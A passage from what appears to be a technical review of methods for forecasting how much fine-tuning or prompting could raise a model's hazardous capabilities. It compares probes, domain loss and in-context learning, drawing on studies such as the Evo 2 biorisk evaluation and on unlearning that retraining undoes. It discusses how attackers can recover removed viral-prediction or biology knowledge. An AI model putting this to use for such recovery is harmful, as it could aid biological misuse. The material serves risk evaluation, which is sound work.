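The closest comparison on hazardous material involves Evo 2, a model that predicts a DNA sequence one letter at a time, much as a language model predicts text. To make misuse harder, its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) from its training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how much of the missing ability fine-tuning and probing could recover from the 7-billion-weight version. Their test suite, BioRiskEval, measures how well the model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and virulence.

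The sequence test measured Evo 2's perplexity on held-out viruses after fine-tuning on related ones. When one species was held out, Evo 2's perplexity on it fell within 50 steps (0.72 GPU-hours) to the level of harmless DNA from the original training data. Lowering perplexity was much harder when a whole genus, a broader group, was held out. In one virus family, 1,000 steps cut perplexity by about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps had no significant effect.

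The mutation test used 16 published sets of laboratory measurements, covering about 156,000 mutants. Evo 2 assigns a probability to any DNA sequence, and Wei and colleagues used the logarithm of that probability to estimate each mutant's fitness. They then calculated the absolute rank correlation between estimated and measured fitness and averaged it over the datasets. The unmodified model scored 0.034. After 2,000 fine-tuning steps on viral sequences, which took 28.9 GPU-hours, it scored 0.164. That was close to the score of ESM 2, a protein model whose training data had not been filtered in this way.

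They also trained a linear regression to predict fitness from the activations. They trained it on 400 labelled mutants from each of 14 datasets, used another 100 from each to choose the layer, and tested it on the remaining 148,505. As a control, they did the same with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text model that has the same number of layers and activation size as Evo 2 but was not trained on DNA sequences.

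| Prediction of mutation effects | Unmodified model | After 2,000 fine-tuning steps |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2's own probabilities | 0.034 | 0.164 |
| Probe on Evo 2, layer chosen on validation data | 0.159 | Nearly unchanged |
| Probe on Evo 2, layer chosen by training error | 0.151 | Nearly unchanged |
| Probe on Llama | About 0.10 | Not applicable |

The probe score would have been a nearly exact forecast. One plausible explanation is that Evo 2 had learned relevant regularities from other organisms' DNA, and fine-tuning taught it to use them when assigning probabilities to viral sequences. This would also explain why the probe score hardly changed.

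But this comparison covers only one model and was made after both results were known, so the close match could be a coincidence. The probe also had the advantage of training on 5,600 fitness measurements, whereas the fine-tuning data contained only viral sequences. An attacker who had the measurements could fine-tune on them too and might beat both scores, so 0.164 is not an upper limit for that attacker. The test sets also differed, since the 0.164 covers all 16 datasets and the probe's score covers held-out mutants from 14. This difference is probably minor, because the score from Evo 2's own probabilities followed the same rising trend on the probe's test set. A bigger limitation is that the probe was trained and tested on mutants of the same proteins, so its score is weak evidence of performance on an unfamiliar virus.

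A correlation of 0.16 is weak. Scale AI, where several of the researchers worked, called a correlation of around 0.2 "far too low for reliable malicious use".

The virulence test measured how well a probe could predict the lethality of influenza A strains in mice. Wei and colleagues trained the probe on 37 strains and tested it on 332 others. At the best layer, its predictions correlated with measured lethality at 0.46, 77% higher than Llama's best result of about 0.26. They then fine-tuned Evo 2 on influenza sequences. Its perplexity fell sharply within 100 steps, but the best correlation rose by only 5% after 200 steps. They concluded that perplexity may be a poor proxy for what a model has learned about virulence.

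The 0.46 is probably too high because it is the highest test score across the layers, with no validation set used to choose the layer. Training error can't show which layer is best either, since each strain comes with 4,096 activations per layer and a regression on 37 strains can usually fit its training data perfectly. Llama had the same advantage, so the comparison between the two models is more informative than the 0.46. Closely related strains may also be similarly lethal, in which case a probe could do fairly well by recognising lineages.

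More importantly for forecasting, Wei and colleagues tested how well a probe predicted virulence before and after fine-tuning. This kind of fine-tuning added little that a linear probe could use. The result doesn't show how well a model would predict virulence after fine-tuning on the lethality measurements themselves.

### Has the probe just learned the task?

A probe is trained on correct answers, so its score partly reflects what it learned from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to label parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always have label 17. A probe can only get these labels right by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the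 probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, giving a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes had nearly the same accuracy on the real task, but the neural network could have got much of its score by memorising words. The layer that looks best can also depend on whether layers are compared by accuracy or selectivity. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0).

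Control tasks are still a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, recommends high selectivity as evidence that a probe has found something real. But control tasks can mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe based on prompting a language model. It did well on random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations. A probe that needs many examples to learn the task produces a longer code, so memorisation counts against it.

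Random labels are a less useful control for hazard-test questions. Words recur in Hewitt and Liang's test data, so a probe can score above chance by memorising their labels. If each test question is new, no probe can predict its random label better than chance. Villuri and colleagues instead compare probes with predictions made without the activations. When models wrote their own answers, a baseline that used ten features of the visible text matched or beat the probes. This control seems more relevant to forecasting, because evaluators can already read the text.

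Another control is to train the same probe on a different model. A copy of the model with random weights still passes on some information about its input, so training a probe on it shows how much can be predicted from the labels and raw input alone. The Evo 2 study used an unrelated model, Llama, for a similar purpose. The Llama probe scored about 0.10 on mutation effects, about three times what the unmodified Evo 2 achieved with its own probabilities. The Evo 2 probe scored about 0.05 higher than the Llama probe, so up to two-thirds of the Evo 2 probe's score may have come from the labelled data and general features of the sequences. The 0.05 gap is better evidence of what Evo 2 had learned from DNA.

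This control is harder to use with text, since nearly every large language model knows some biology. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor et al., 2026) trains classifiers to predict whether a model will answer correctly, using either that model's own activations or those of other models. If other models' activations work just as well, the classifier may mostly be detecting which questions are easy.

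### Why a probe score does not bound the ceiling

Fine-tuning can raise a model's performance well above its original probe score. Zhou and Srikumar trained small neural-network classifiers on the activations of five sizes of BERT before and after fine-tuning. The task was a harmless one, sorting questions into 50 categories.

| Model | Weights (millions) | Accuracy before fine-tuning (%) | Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) |
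|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | 68.1 | 84.0 |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 | 74.1 | 88.4 |
| BERT-small | 29.1 | 81.3 | 89.6 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | 80.7 | 89.8 |
| BERT-base | 110.1 | 85.2 | 90.4 |

The probe scores rank nine of the ten pairs of models correctly, and the pair they get wrong ends up only 0.2 points apart. However, ranking the models by number of weights gets all ten pairs right and requires no testing. The probe scores also exaggerate the differences between the models. The span is 17 points before fine-tuning but only about six afterwards, because the weakest models gain the most. If hazardous tasks follow this pattern, a low probe score will make a weak model look much safer than it is.

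Probes could underestimate the risk from fine-tuning even more when the knowledge is missing or has been deliberately disrupted. Jang, Hossain and colleagues applied RMU, a method for making a model unlearn a subject, and then found nothing meaningful with probes on WMDP's biology questions (*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, 2025). But in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025), other RMU-treated models recovered to scores between 40% and 56% on WMDP after retraining.

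A probe score can also be too high. A probe only has to recognise a right answer, whereas the attacker may need the model to write one, and training within the attack budget may not teach it to do so. Even on simple classification, fine-tuning sometimes lowers accuracy slightly. When Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned BERT-small to identify the function of prepositions, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.1%. Tasks like predicting virulence are an exception, because an attacker wants the prediction itself. The attacker could use the probe directly, so its true accuracy is a lower bound on what they can achieve.

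Probes also transfer poorly between skills. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on trivia questions to predict whether a model would answer correctly, before it wrote anything. On models of 7 to 70 billion weights, the probes also worked on other knowledge tests but did worse on mathematical reasoning. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, likewise found that probes for errors generalise only within a skill. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), even probes for whether a statement is true have trouble with text written by language models.

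Long tasks are harder still to probe, because a probe usually reads the activations at a single point in the text. Villuri and colleagues gave a model a list of moves on a grid and asked whether a stated final position was correct. When the path was too long for the model to track without writing anything down, the probe's AUC was 0.58, barely above guessing. A model might still solve the problem by writing out each step, and the probe would not detect that ability.

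Small error rates also compound over many steps. A model that completes each step of a 20-step task with an independent probability of 95% finishes the whole task 36% of the time, and at 90% per step that falls to 12%. A forecaster would need to know the success rate per step very accurately, and a probe for factual knowledge doesn't measure it. A model could also know all the relevant facts about computer security and still fail for the general reasons that gpt-oss did in OpenAI's hacking tests, such as abandoning a promising approach.

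## Loss on held-out domain text

Training a probe requires questions with known answers. Domain loss requires only text that the model hasn't seen, such as a set of recent virology papers. The evaluator runs the model over the text and records the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens, the loss per token is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

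measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Perplexity is e^L. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of ln 8, or 2.08 nats. Its perplexity is 8, the same as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens each time.

Neither number allows a fair comparison between models with different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Some tokenizers produce fewer, longer tokens, and longer tokens are harder to guess. The solution is to divide by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. If the text takes up B bytes (in plain English, one byte per character), then

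bits per byte = L × N / (B × ln 2),

where ln 2 converts nats to bits. The table compares two invented models on the same 12,000 bytes of text.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token | 4 | 3 |
| Number of tokens | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Total loss (nats) | 6,000 | 7,200 |
| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.87 |

Model Q has the lower loss per token and the lower perplexity, but it predicts the text worse. Many researchers use bits per character, which is nearly the same as bits per byte for English. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) factors it into loss per token and tokens per character. A compression program could use the model's predictions to shrink the text to about this many bits per character, which is why these papers often discuss compression.

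### Loss and benchmark scores

Loss tracks ability well across a wide range of models. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 public models from different developers on 12 harmless benchmarks. It measured loss in bits per character on web pages, code and mathematics papers, and gave every model the same 1,900 tokens of context because models predict better when they see more preceding text. Average scores fell almost linearly as bits per character rose, with a correlation of −0.93 and a typical error of 3.1 points.

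An error of that size matters little when comparing a weak model with a strong one, but a lot when comparing models of similar strength. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the line orders two models correctly about 99% of the time when it puts them 10 points apart, and about 68% of the time when it puts them two points apart.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them at regular intervals on 12 harmless benchmarks. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, largely regardless of their size or how long they had trained. On eight benchmarks, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which included GSM8K and MMLU (a four-option test of academic knowledge), every model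 scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The threshold on MMLU remained when they measured the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy.

WMDP has the same format as MMLU and may well have a similar loss threshold. If so, two models could both score 25% even though one was much closer to the threshold, and their losses would show which one. But an evaluator wouldn't know the threshold in advance, because the figure of 2.2 applies to one mixture of text, one tokenizer and one architecture.

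Evaluators need to measure a model's loss on the domain text itself, because models with similar general loss can differ on it. Brandfonbrener, Anand and Vyas (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that a model's training loss predicts its loss on other text through a shifted power law, y = K(x − a)^k + b, where x and y are the two losses and the other letters are fitted constants. However, the curve depends on the model's pre-training data, which *LLMs on the Line* (2025) identifies as the most important influence on such curves. A developer who filtered out virology could therefore produce a model with an unremarkable general loss and a high loss on virology papers.

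Predicting a task score from loss is less dependable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task scores closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

These studies all measured scores without fine-tuning. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports results after fine-tuning, but for models of particle physics. Across 141 pre-trained checkpoints from one model family, those with lower loss were better at rejecting background events after fine-tuning. However, the checkpoints varied widely in training compute, so the comparison is again between weak and strong models.

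### Fifty versions of one model

An evaluator often has to compare models of about the same size. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) continued pre-training a one-billion-parameter model for 100 billion tokens in 50 different ways. Thirty-five variants combined seven training objectives with five learning rates. The other 15 differed in their mix of sources, document length, or whether documents were labeled with their source.

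One objective was ordinary next-token prediction. Another was span corruption, in which the model fills in short stretches deleted from a passage, and several others combined gap-filling with left-to-right prediction. The team fine-tuned every variant on three groups of harmless tasks: commonsense reasoning, answering questions using a retrieved document, and answering questions from memory. The table shows each signal's pairwise accuracy, in percent, over the 1,225 possible pairs.

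| Signal | Commonsense | With a document | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33.2 | 38.0 | 35.4 |
| Span-corruption perplexity | 70.3 | 62.2 | 60.9 |
| Few-shot score, commonsense | 57.3 | 56.9 | 52.5 |
| Few-shot score, with a document | 69.6 | 76.6 | 70.4 |
| Few-shot score, from memory | 43.7 | 44.7 | 46.7 |
| All five, simple combination | 62.2 | 59.8 | 56.4 |
| All five, learned combination | 75.3 | 72.7 | 75.3 |

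Ordinary perplexity did worse than guessing on all three groups, and it was least accurate for the pairs that ended up furthest apart. Choosing the variant with the higher perplexity would have been right 62% to 67% of the time. That would be a bad rule to use elsewhere, because the reversal probably comes from how Zeng and colleagues made the variants.

The training objective is one likely cause. A model trained to fill gaps (span corruption) gets less practice at predicting the next token, so its ordinary perplexity rises, but gap-filling prepared models well for these tasks. The span-corruption variant with the highest learning rate had the worst ordinary perplexity of all 50 variants, yet its commonsense score of about 75% was among the highest. The next-token variant with the lowest learning rate tied for the best perplexity and scored about 70%.

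Learning rate had a similar effect even when the objective stayed the same. Five variants were trained to predict the rest of a passage from its opening. Each increase in the learning rate raised the commonsense score, from 70% at the lowest rate to over 73% at the highest, while ordinary perplexity stayed the same or got worse.

The choice of text also put perplexity at a disadvantage. Zeng and colleagues measured it on the Pile, a general collection that includes code, papers and books, rather than on text resembling the tasks. Variants trained only on web pages predicted the Pile worse than matching variants trained on the default mixture, but did better at commonsense reasoning. The study is therefore good evidence against using general perplexity to rank models with different training recipes, but much weaker evidence against using domain loss, which it didn't test. Its variants also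 differed more in training objective than most released language models do, since nearly all of those learn mainly by next-token prediction.

Differences in training objective may explain both why span-corruption perplexity did well and why ordinary perplexity did badly. Variants trained on gap-filling were better at it, and they also tended to fine-tune well on commonsense reasoning. Span-corruption perplexity could therefore rank many pairs correctly just by separating the variants by training objective. This would help less with ordinary released models, whose training objectives differ less.

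The best single predictor was the few-shot score on questions with a retrieved document. It predicted results on the other two task groups better than their own few-shot scores did. The few-shot score for answering from memory, the closest of the three to a test of hazardous knowledge, predicted results worse than guessing would, even on its own task.

Learning rate may explain part of this too. For six of the seven objectives, the few-shot score with a document varied by no more than three points across the three lowest learning rates, then jumped by four to seven points at the next one. Zeng and colleagues don't explain the jump. Variants trained with high learning rates mostly scored best after fine-tuning, so a signal that separated them from the rest would look accurate. The published results also seem to contain a few errors. Two pairs of variants have identical values for all five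 signals, and one variant's fine-tuned score for answering from memory is 0.15, while the most similar variants scored 36 to 39. These errors affect too few pairs to change the overall results.

To combine the signals, the team trained a classifier on pairs from 30 of the variants and tested it on pairs from the other 20, repeating this for 20 random splits. The best few-shot signal alone was right 69%, 72% and 68% of the time on the same splits, so the classifier added about seven points on two task groups and almost nothing on the third. A classifier trained on one task group lost at most five points on another. But random splits put close relatives of the test models in the training set. The classifier also relied on ordinary perplexity, and Zeng and colleagues attribute this reliance to the reversed relationship. The same classifier could do much worse on models from other developers,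 where the relationship may not be reversed.

The classifier was more accurate on pairs of models that differed more after fine-tuning. It was right about half the time for the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps and about 90% of the time for the fifth with the largest. The best variant was always among its top seven or eight. If each pool held the 20 test variants, as seems likely, an evaluator could have skipped 60% to 65% of the fine-tuning runs on these harmless tasks and still found the best model.

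### Longer pre-training can make a model harder to fine-tune

More pre-training normally lowers a model's loss. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also improves the model after fine-tuning. They took checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion weights, and trained each to follow instructions, using the learning rate that worked best for it. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to the last checkpoint, at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the last checkpoint did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one at 2.3 trillion tokens, and about 2% worse on standard question sets. It performed roughly as well as a checkpoint with half as much pre-training. They called this modest drop "catastrophic overtraining".

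Their explanation is that longer training leaves the weights more sensitive to change. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, the models that had trained longest suffered the most damage. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, express the same idea as an approximation. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, then

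loss afterwards ≈ loss before + ½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ,

where ‖Δ‖ is the distance moved and κ is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in that direction. Take one invented model with a loss of 2.60 and a curvature of 1, and another with a loss of 2.55 and a curvature of 4. If ‖Δ‖² is 0.1 for both, their losses afterwards are 2.65 and 2.75. The second model starts ahead and finishes behind, and an evaluator who had measured only the starting loss would have ranked them the wrong way round.

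The loss in this formula is on the original pre-training text, so it measures how much general ability the model forgets. Forgetting matters to an attacker only if the hazardous task needs abilities that the attack's own data doesn't cover. Answering a hard biology question probably needs such abilities. In controlled experiments on a model with 30 million weights, Springer and colleagues again tuned the learning rate for each checkpoint. Very long pre-training eventually worsened general text prediction after fine-tuning on four of six datasets, but it worsened performance on the fine-tuned task for only two.

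The number of tokens may not be the cause. Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of pre-training because this lowers the loss. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, tracked SmolLM3-3B through this stage. The model's sensitivity stayed flat while the learning rate was constant. When the rate fell, both its sensitivity and the amount it forgot during fine-tuning rose. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

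In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of 1 and 8 billion weights with and without the final reduction in learning rate. Compared with the best of the other models, those trained without the reduction had higher losses, by 0.071 at 1 billion weights and 0.127 at 8 billion. After each model was fine-tuned at its best learning rate, they scored higher on average than the best alternatives on harmless benchmarks, by 0.3 and 1.1 points. The 0.3-point difference is small enough to be noise, but the 1.1-point difference is less likely to be.

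Weight decay, an ordinary training setting that steadily shrinks a model's weights, can have the same effect. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied its strength in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. In a one-billion-weight model with long pre-training, two stronger settings raised the loss from 2.61 to 2.62 and 2.71, but both versions did noticeably better after fine-tuning on six reasoning datasets, two of which covered medicine and biomedical research. Overall, lower loss still tended to go with better fine-tuned scores, although no group had more than ten models. Han and colleagues also found that the models on which linear probes for sentiment and topic worked best tended to fine-tune best, which is modest support for using probes as a signal.

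Two models with equal loss can respond differently to fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues pre-trained small models with a method designed to find low-curvature solutions. These models forgot less than conventionally trained models when both started at the same loss and were fine-tuned to the same level on a new task.

Loss can also mislead when an attack uses reinforcement learning, which needs the model to produce a good answer at least occasionally. Loss is an average, so it can fall when the model improves on the most common kind of problem but gets worse at a rarer kind. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) demonstrates this on an artificial task of finding paths through graphs. Late in pre-training, the loss kept falling while the model became less likely to produce correct paths for the less common type of graph, which made it a worse starting point for reinforcement learning.

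A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee a high fine-tuned ceiling, even if two models look otherwise similar. In most of the measured reversals, the model with the lower loss scored only one to three points worse after fine-tuning, which is small compared with the differences between weak and strong models. Springer and colleagues also found no overtraining in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens. Overtraining is an unreliable defence, because Rofin and colleagues found that fine-tuning at a low learning rate preserves more of a model's original ability, so an attacker can avoid some of the damage.

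### Which text to hold out

Loss predicts test scores better when the text is close to the subject of the test. When Huang and colleagues replaced web pages with textbooks, the correlation between bits per character and MMLU scores strengthened from −0.89 to −0.93. The correlation was much weaker when they used code to predict general knowledge scores, or web pages to predict mathematics scores. For mathematics problems that models solve by writing programs, a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted scores better than either did alone.

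By analogy, evaluators could reasonably use loss on textbooks and review papers to forecast WMDP scores, and loss on laboratory protocols to forecast scores on the troubleshooting tests. For capture-the-flag exercises, they could use code and published analyses of vulnerabilities, but loss on these would not have detected the poor time management that limited gpt-oss's performance. These choices of text are guesses, because the evidence comes from harmless benchmarks and models without fine-tuning. Even when the text is well matched, lower loss may not mean greater capability. In the Evo 2 study, perplexity on influenza sequences fell sharply while a probe's predictions of virulence barely improved.

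The measurement needs fairly little text. Huang and colleagues found that the correlation stopped improving at about 3 million characters, or roughly 750,000 tokens. A model with 8 billion weights can process that much in minutes on a single modern processor. Evaluators can also keep sensitive documents private and publish only the loss.

A bigger difficulty is that very few tokens depend on the knowledge that matters. Suppose a 100-token passage contains one key technical term, and learning the fact behind it raises the model's probability for that term from 1% to 50%. The loss on that token falls by ln 50, or 3.9 nats, but the average over the passage falls by only 0.039 nats. Predicting scientific writing style slightly better could easily change the average more. Evaluators could score only the important terms, but this is close to ranking answers by likelihood, which is a separate signal.

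Contamination makes a model look more knowledgeable than it is. If a model has memorised a tenth of the test text, and scores 0.05 bits per byte on that part and 0.80 on the rest, its average is 0.725. An equally able model that was not trained on the text would score 0.80. Huang and colleagues reduced this risk by using the newest documents they could find. They also looked for signs that models had been trained on benchmark questions by averaging the loss over the 20% of tokens to which each model gave the lowest probability. An unusually low average suggests that the model was trained on the text. They excluded the Qwen models from their mathematics results on this evidence.

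Repetition also lowers the loss. Papers contain copyright notices, standard headings and phrases that recur throughout the document, and a model can predict later copies from earlier ones without knowing any biology. Evaluators should remove duplicate passages and boilerplate, and give every model the same documents in the same order.

Post-training, by contrast, tends to raise the loss. Training a model to answer users' requests tunes it to conversations, so it may predict a page from a journal worse than it did before, even if it has lost no knowledge. Huang and colleagues excluded such models from their study because the models no longer predict arbitrary text well. The fairest comparison is between base models, which have only been pre-trained, but some developers release only the post-trained version. In that case, the domain loss will tend to underestimate the model's knowledge, and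 so what an attacker could get out of it.

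## Performance with solved examples in the prompt

Solved examples can counteract some of the habits that post-training leaves in a model, because they show what kind of answer should come next. The evaluator writes N questions with their correct answers, adds an unanswered question, and lets the model continue the text. Researchers call this in-context learning. The weights stay the same, but the model's activations on the last question now depend on the examples. When *Structured Prompting* (2022) was published, most models could read only about 2,000 tokens, enough for 5 to 100 examples. Many models can now read hundreds or thousands of examples, as many as some people use for fine-tuning.

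Fine-tuning on the same N examples would also adapt the model to the task. If prompting and fine-tuning give similar results, an evaluator could estimate the outcome of a small fine-tuning run without carrying it out. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) already relies on this similarity to choose training data with little compute. It puts a set of examples in the prompt to approximate the effect of training on them.

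### Is in-context learning a kind of training?

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that a prompt has the same effect as a small change to the weights. In each layer of a transformer, the attention step gathers information from earlier tokens and passes it to a small network, whose first operation is to multiply by a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention output for the final question without the examples, and a + d the output with them. The network then computes Wa or W(a + d). It would get the second result without seeing the examples if W became W + ΔW, where

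ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

This works because ΔW multiplied by a is exactly Wd. ΔW also has rank one, so it is equivalent to a low-rank adapter whose two matrices are a single column and a single row.

The formula alone doesn't make in-context learning equivalent to fine-tuning. Such a ΔW exists for any prompt, even one without solved examples, and it changes with the question, whereas fine-tuning makes one change for all questions. Dherin and colleagues get closer to an equivalence in a simplified model with hand-picked weights, where the examples have exactly the effect of one step of gradient descent, the standard training method, which moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. They also trained an ordinary transformer to fit straight-line relationships (linear regression), and its error fell in similar ways when it was given examples in the prompt and when it was fine-tuned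 on them. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory but again tests it on linear regression and leaves language models to future work.

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue that in-context learning in real language models is probably not equivalent to gradient descent. The earlier experiments used models trained on sequences of solved problems, while language models acquire in-context learning from ordinary text. One of the theoretical constructions requires some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, and LLaMA's are not. Reordering the examples in a prompt also changes a language model's answers, but it can't change a gradient step on a batch, which averages over the examples.

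Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning and fine-tuning in LLaMA-7B, using up to eight examples from harmless classification tasks. In-context learning was usually more accurate. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave accuracies of 36% to 49% on the four tasks. It took 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%, which they describe as comparable to in-context learning with far fewer examples.

This is good evidence that the two processes differ, but a forecast can still work as long as the models that do best with examples in the prompt also do best after fine-tuning, for whatever reason.

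### Reading the curve

An evaluator can run the same test with 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 examples in the prompt and plot the score against the number of examples. Each plotted score should be an average over several random draws of examples in shuffled order, because order can affect the score. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) found that grouping examples by their answer cut accuracy by 25.7 points in one harmless test with 1,169 examples.

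The curve's starting point, slope and plateau may reflect different things. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, treat the model as if it were working out which task the prompt comes from. In the simplest case, the model gives the tested task a starting probability of ρ. The right answer has probability p if the prompt comes from that task and q if it doesn't. After n examples, the probability of the right answer is

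P(n) = [ρpⁿ⁺¹ + (1 − ρ)qⁿ⁺¹] / [ρpⁿ + (1 − ρ)qⁿ].

(Arora and colleagues also multiply n by a fitted constant for how much each example counts.) The more capable of two models can score lower without examples. In an invented case where both models have q = 0.2, Model J has ρ = 0.01 and p = 0.8, so it starts at 0.21 and reaches 0.75 after five examples. Model K has ρ = 0.5 and p = 0.5, so it starts at 0.35 but reaches only 0.50.

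On this account, the curve's plateau is the most useful part for forecasting elicitation, and its starting point is the least useful. Refusal training could lower ρ without changing p. Arora and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training made harmful behaviour less likely at the start, but the behaviour returned when the prompt contained enough examples. Their tests measured willingness to behave harmfully, so they are weak evidence about hazardous skill.

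A common formula for predicting the plateau from a few short prompts is a power law, error = Cn^(−α) + F, where n is the number of examples in the prompt and F is the error that remains however large n gets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 70% of questions wrong with one example, 55% with four and 47.5% with 16. The error falls by 15 points and then by 7.5, so each fourfold increase in examples brings half the previous gain. If this continues, the percentage error is 30/√n + 40. The forecast score is then 58.1% with 256 examples and 60% at the plateau.

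A 500-question test can easily be off by one percentage point, which is enough to change this forecast a lot. If the error rate with 16 examples were 46.5% instead of 47.5%, the predicted plateau would be 64.6%, and at 48.5% it would be 56.5%.

Arora and colleagues tested extrapolation on small models trained on synthetic text by fitting each formula to the first 5% of the curve and predicting the rest. The typical error was 4.9% of the average value for the Bayesian formula and 6.2% for the power law. On seven real models with 1 to 405 billion weights, both formulas had typical errors of 16% to 17% even when fitted to the whole usable curve, and neither was clearly better. The usable curve excluded the last tenth of each model's context window (the amount of text it can read at once), because many models got worse near the end of it.

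### Fine-tuning on the same examples

Even a perfect extrapolation only predicts the score with more examples in the prompt, not the score after fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by giving 18 open models the same examples in the prompt and through fine-tuning. The harmless task was to learn an artificial grammar from sample strings, then give valid strings a higher probability than strings with one mistake. The table shows the AUC for each model family, where guessing would score 0.5.

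| Model family | 32 examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned, average over runs with 1 to 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Mistral | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Llama-2 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Opt | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Pythia | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3 | 0.59 | 0.88 |

If we break ties using the order in which Ghosh and colleagues list the model families, the prompt scores and the fine-tuned averages rank 18 of the 21 pairs of families the same way. This is closer agreement than one would expect from their summary, where they stress that in-context ability varies widely while fine-tuned ability doesn't. But the fine-tuned averages include runs with very little data, so they partly measure how fast a model learns. With enough examples, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. The prompt scores therefore carried some information about learning speed but none about the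 highest score a model could reach, which was the same for all of them. Hazardous subjects are much harder than a nine-symbol grammar, so the highest scores models can reach on those probably differ more.

Fine-tuning a model on examples doesn't always work better than putting them in its prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used invented facts that no model could have seen before. In one set, the training examples gave a fictional celebrity's name and then a description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. Gemini 1.5 Flash was nearly perfect with all the examples in its prompt. After fine-tuning on them, it scored close to zero, below chance, because it always preferred names that had appeared as answers during training. When the training data also included inferences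 that a model had drawn from the examples, fine-tuning did about as well as the prompt. The prompt score therefore predicted the fine-tuned score well only when those inferences were added.

The same study included a made-up mathematical procedure, on which the prompt score stayed about the same with more examples while fine-tuning kept improving. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports a similar crossover on another harmless task. Three examples in the prompt matched fine-tuning on 5,000, but performance with prompting dropped sharply beyond 900 examples, while fine-tuning continued to benefit from extra data.

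Bertsch and colleagues found that prompts with many solved examples can do very well on harmless classification. A version of Llama-2-7B gained an average of 36.8 points across five datasets when the number of examples rose from 10 to 1,000. On most datasets, fine-tuning with low-rank adapters never beat the long prompt. Full fine-tuning usually gave the highest score, but only with far more examples than the prompt could hold. An attacker with a large dataset could therefore exceed the score where the long prompt levels off, so an evaluator should treat that score as a forecast for a modest attack budget.

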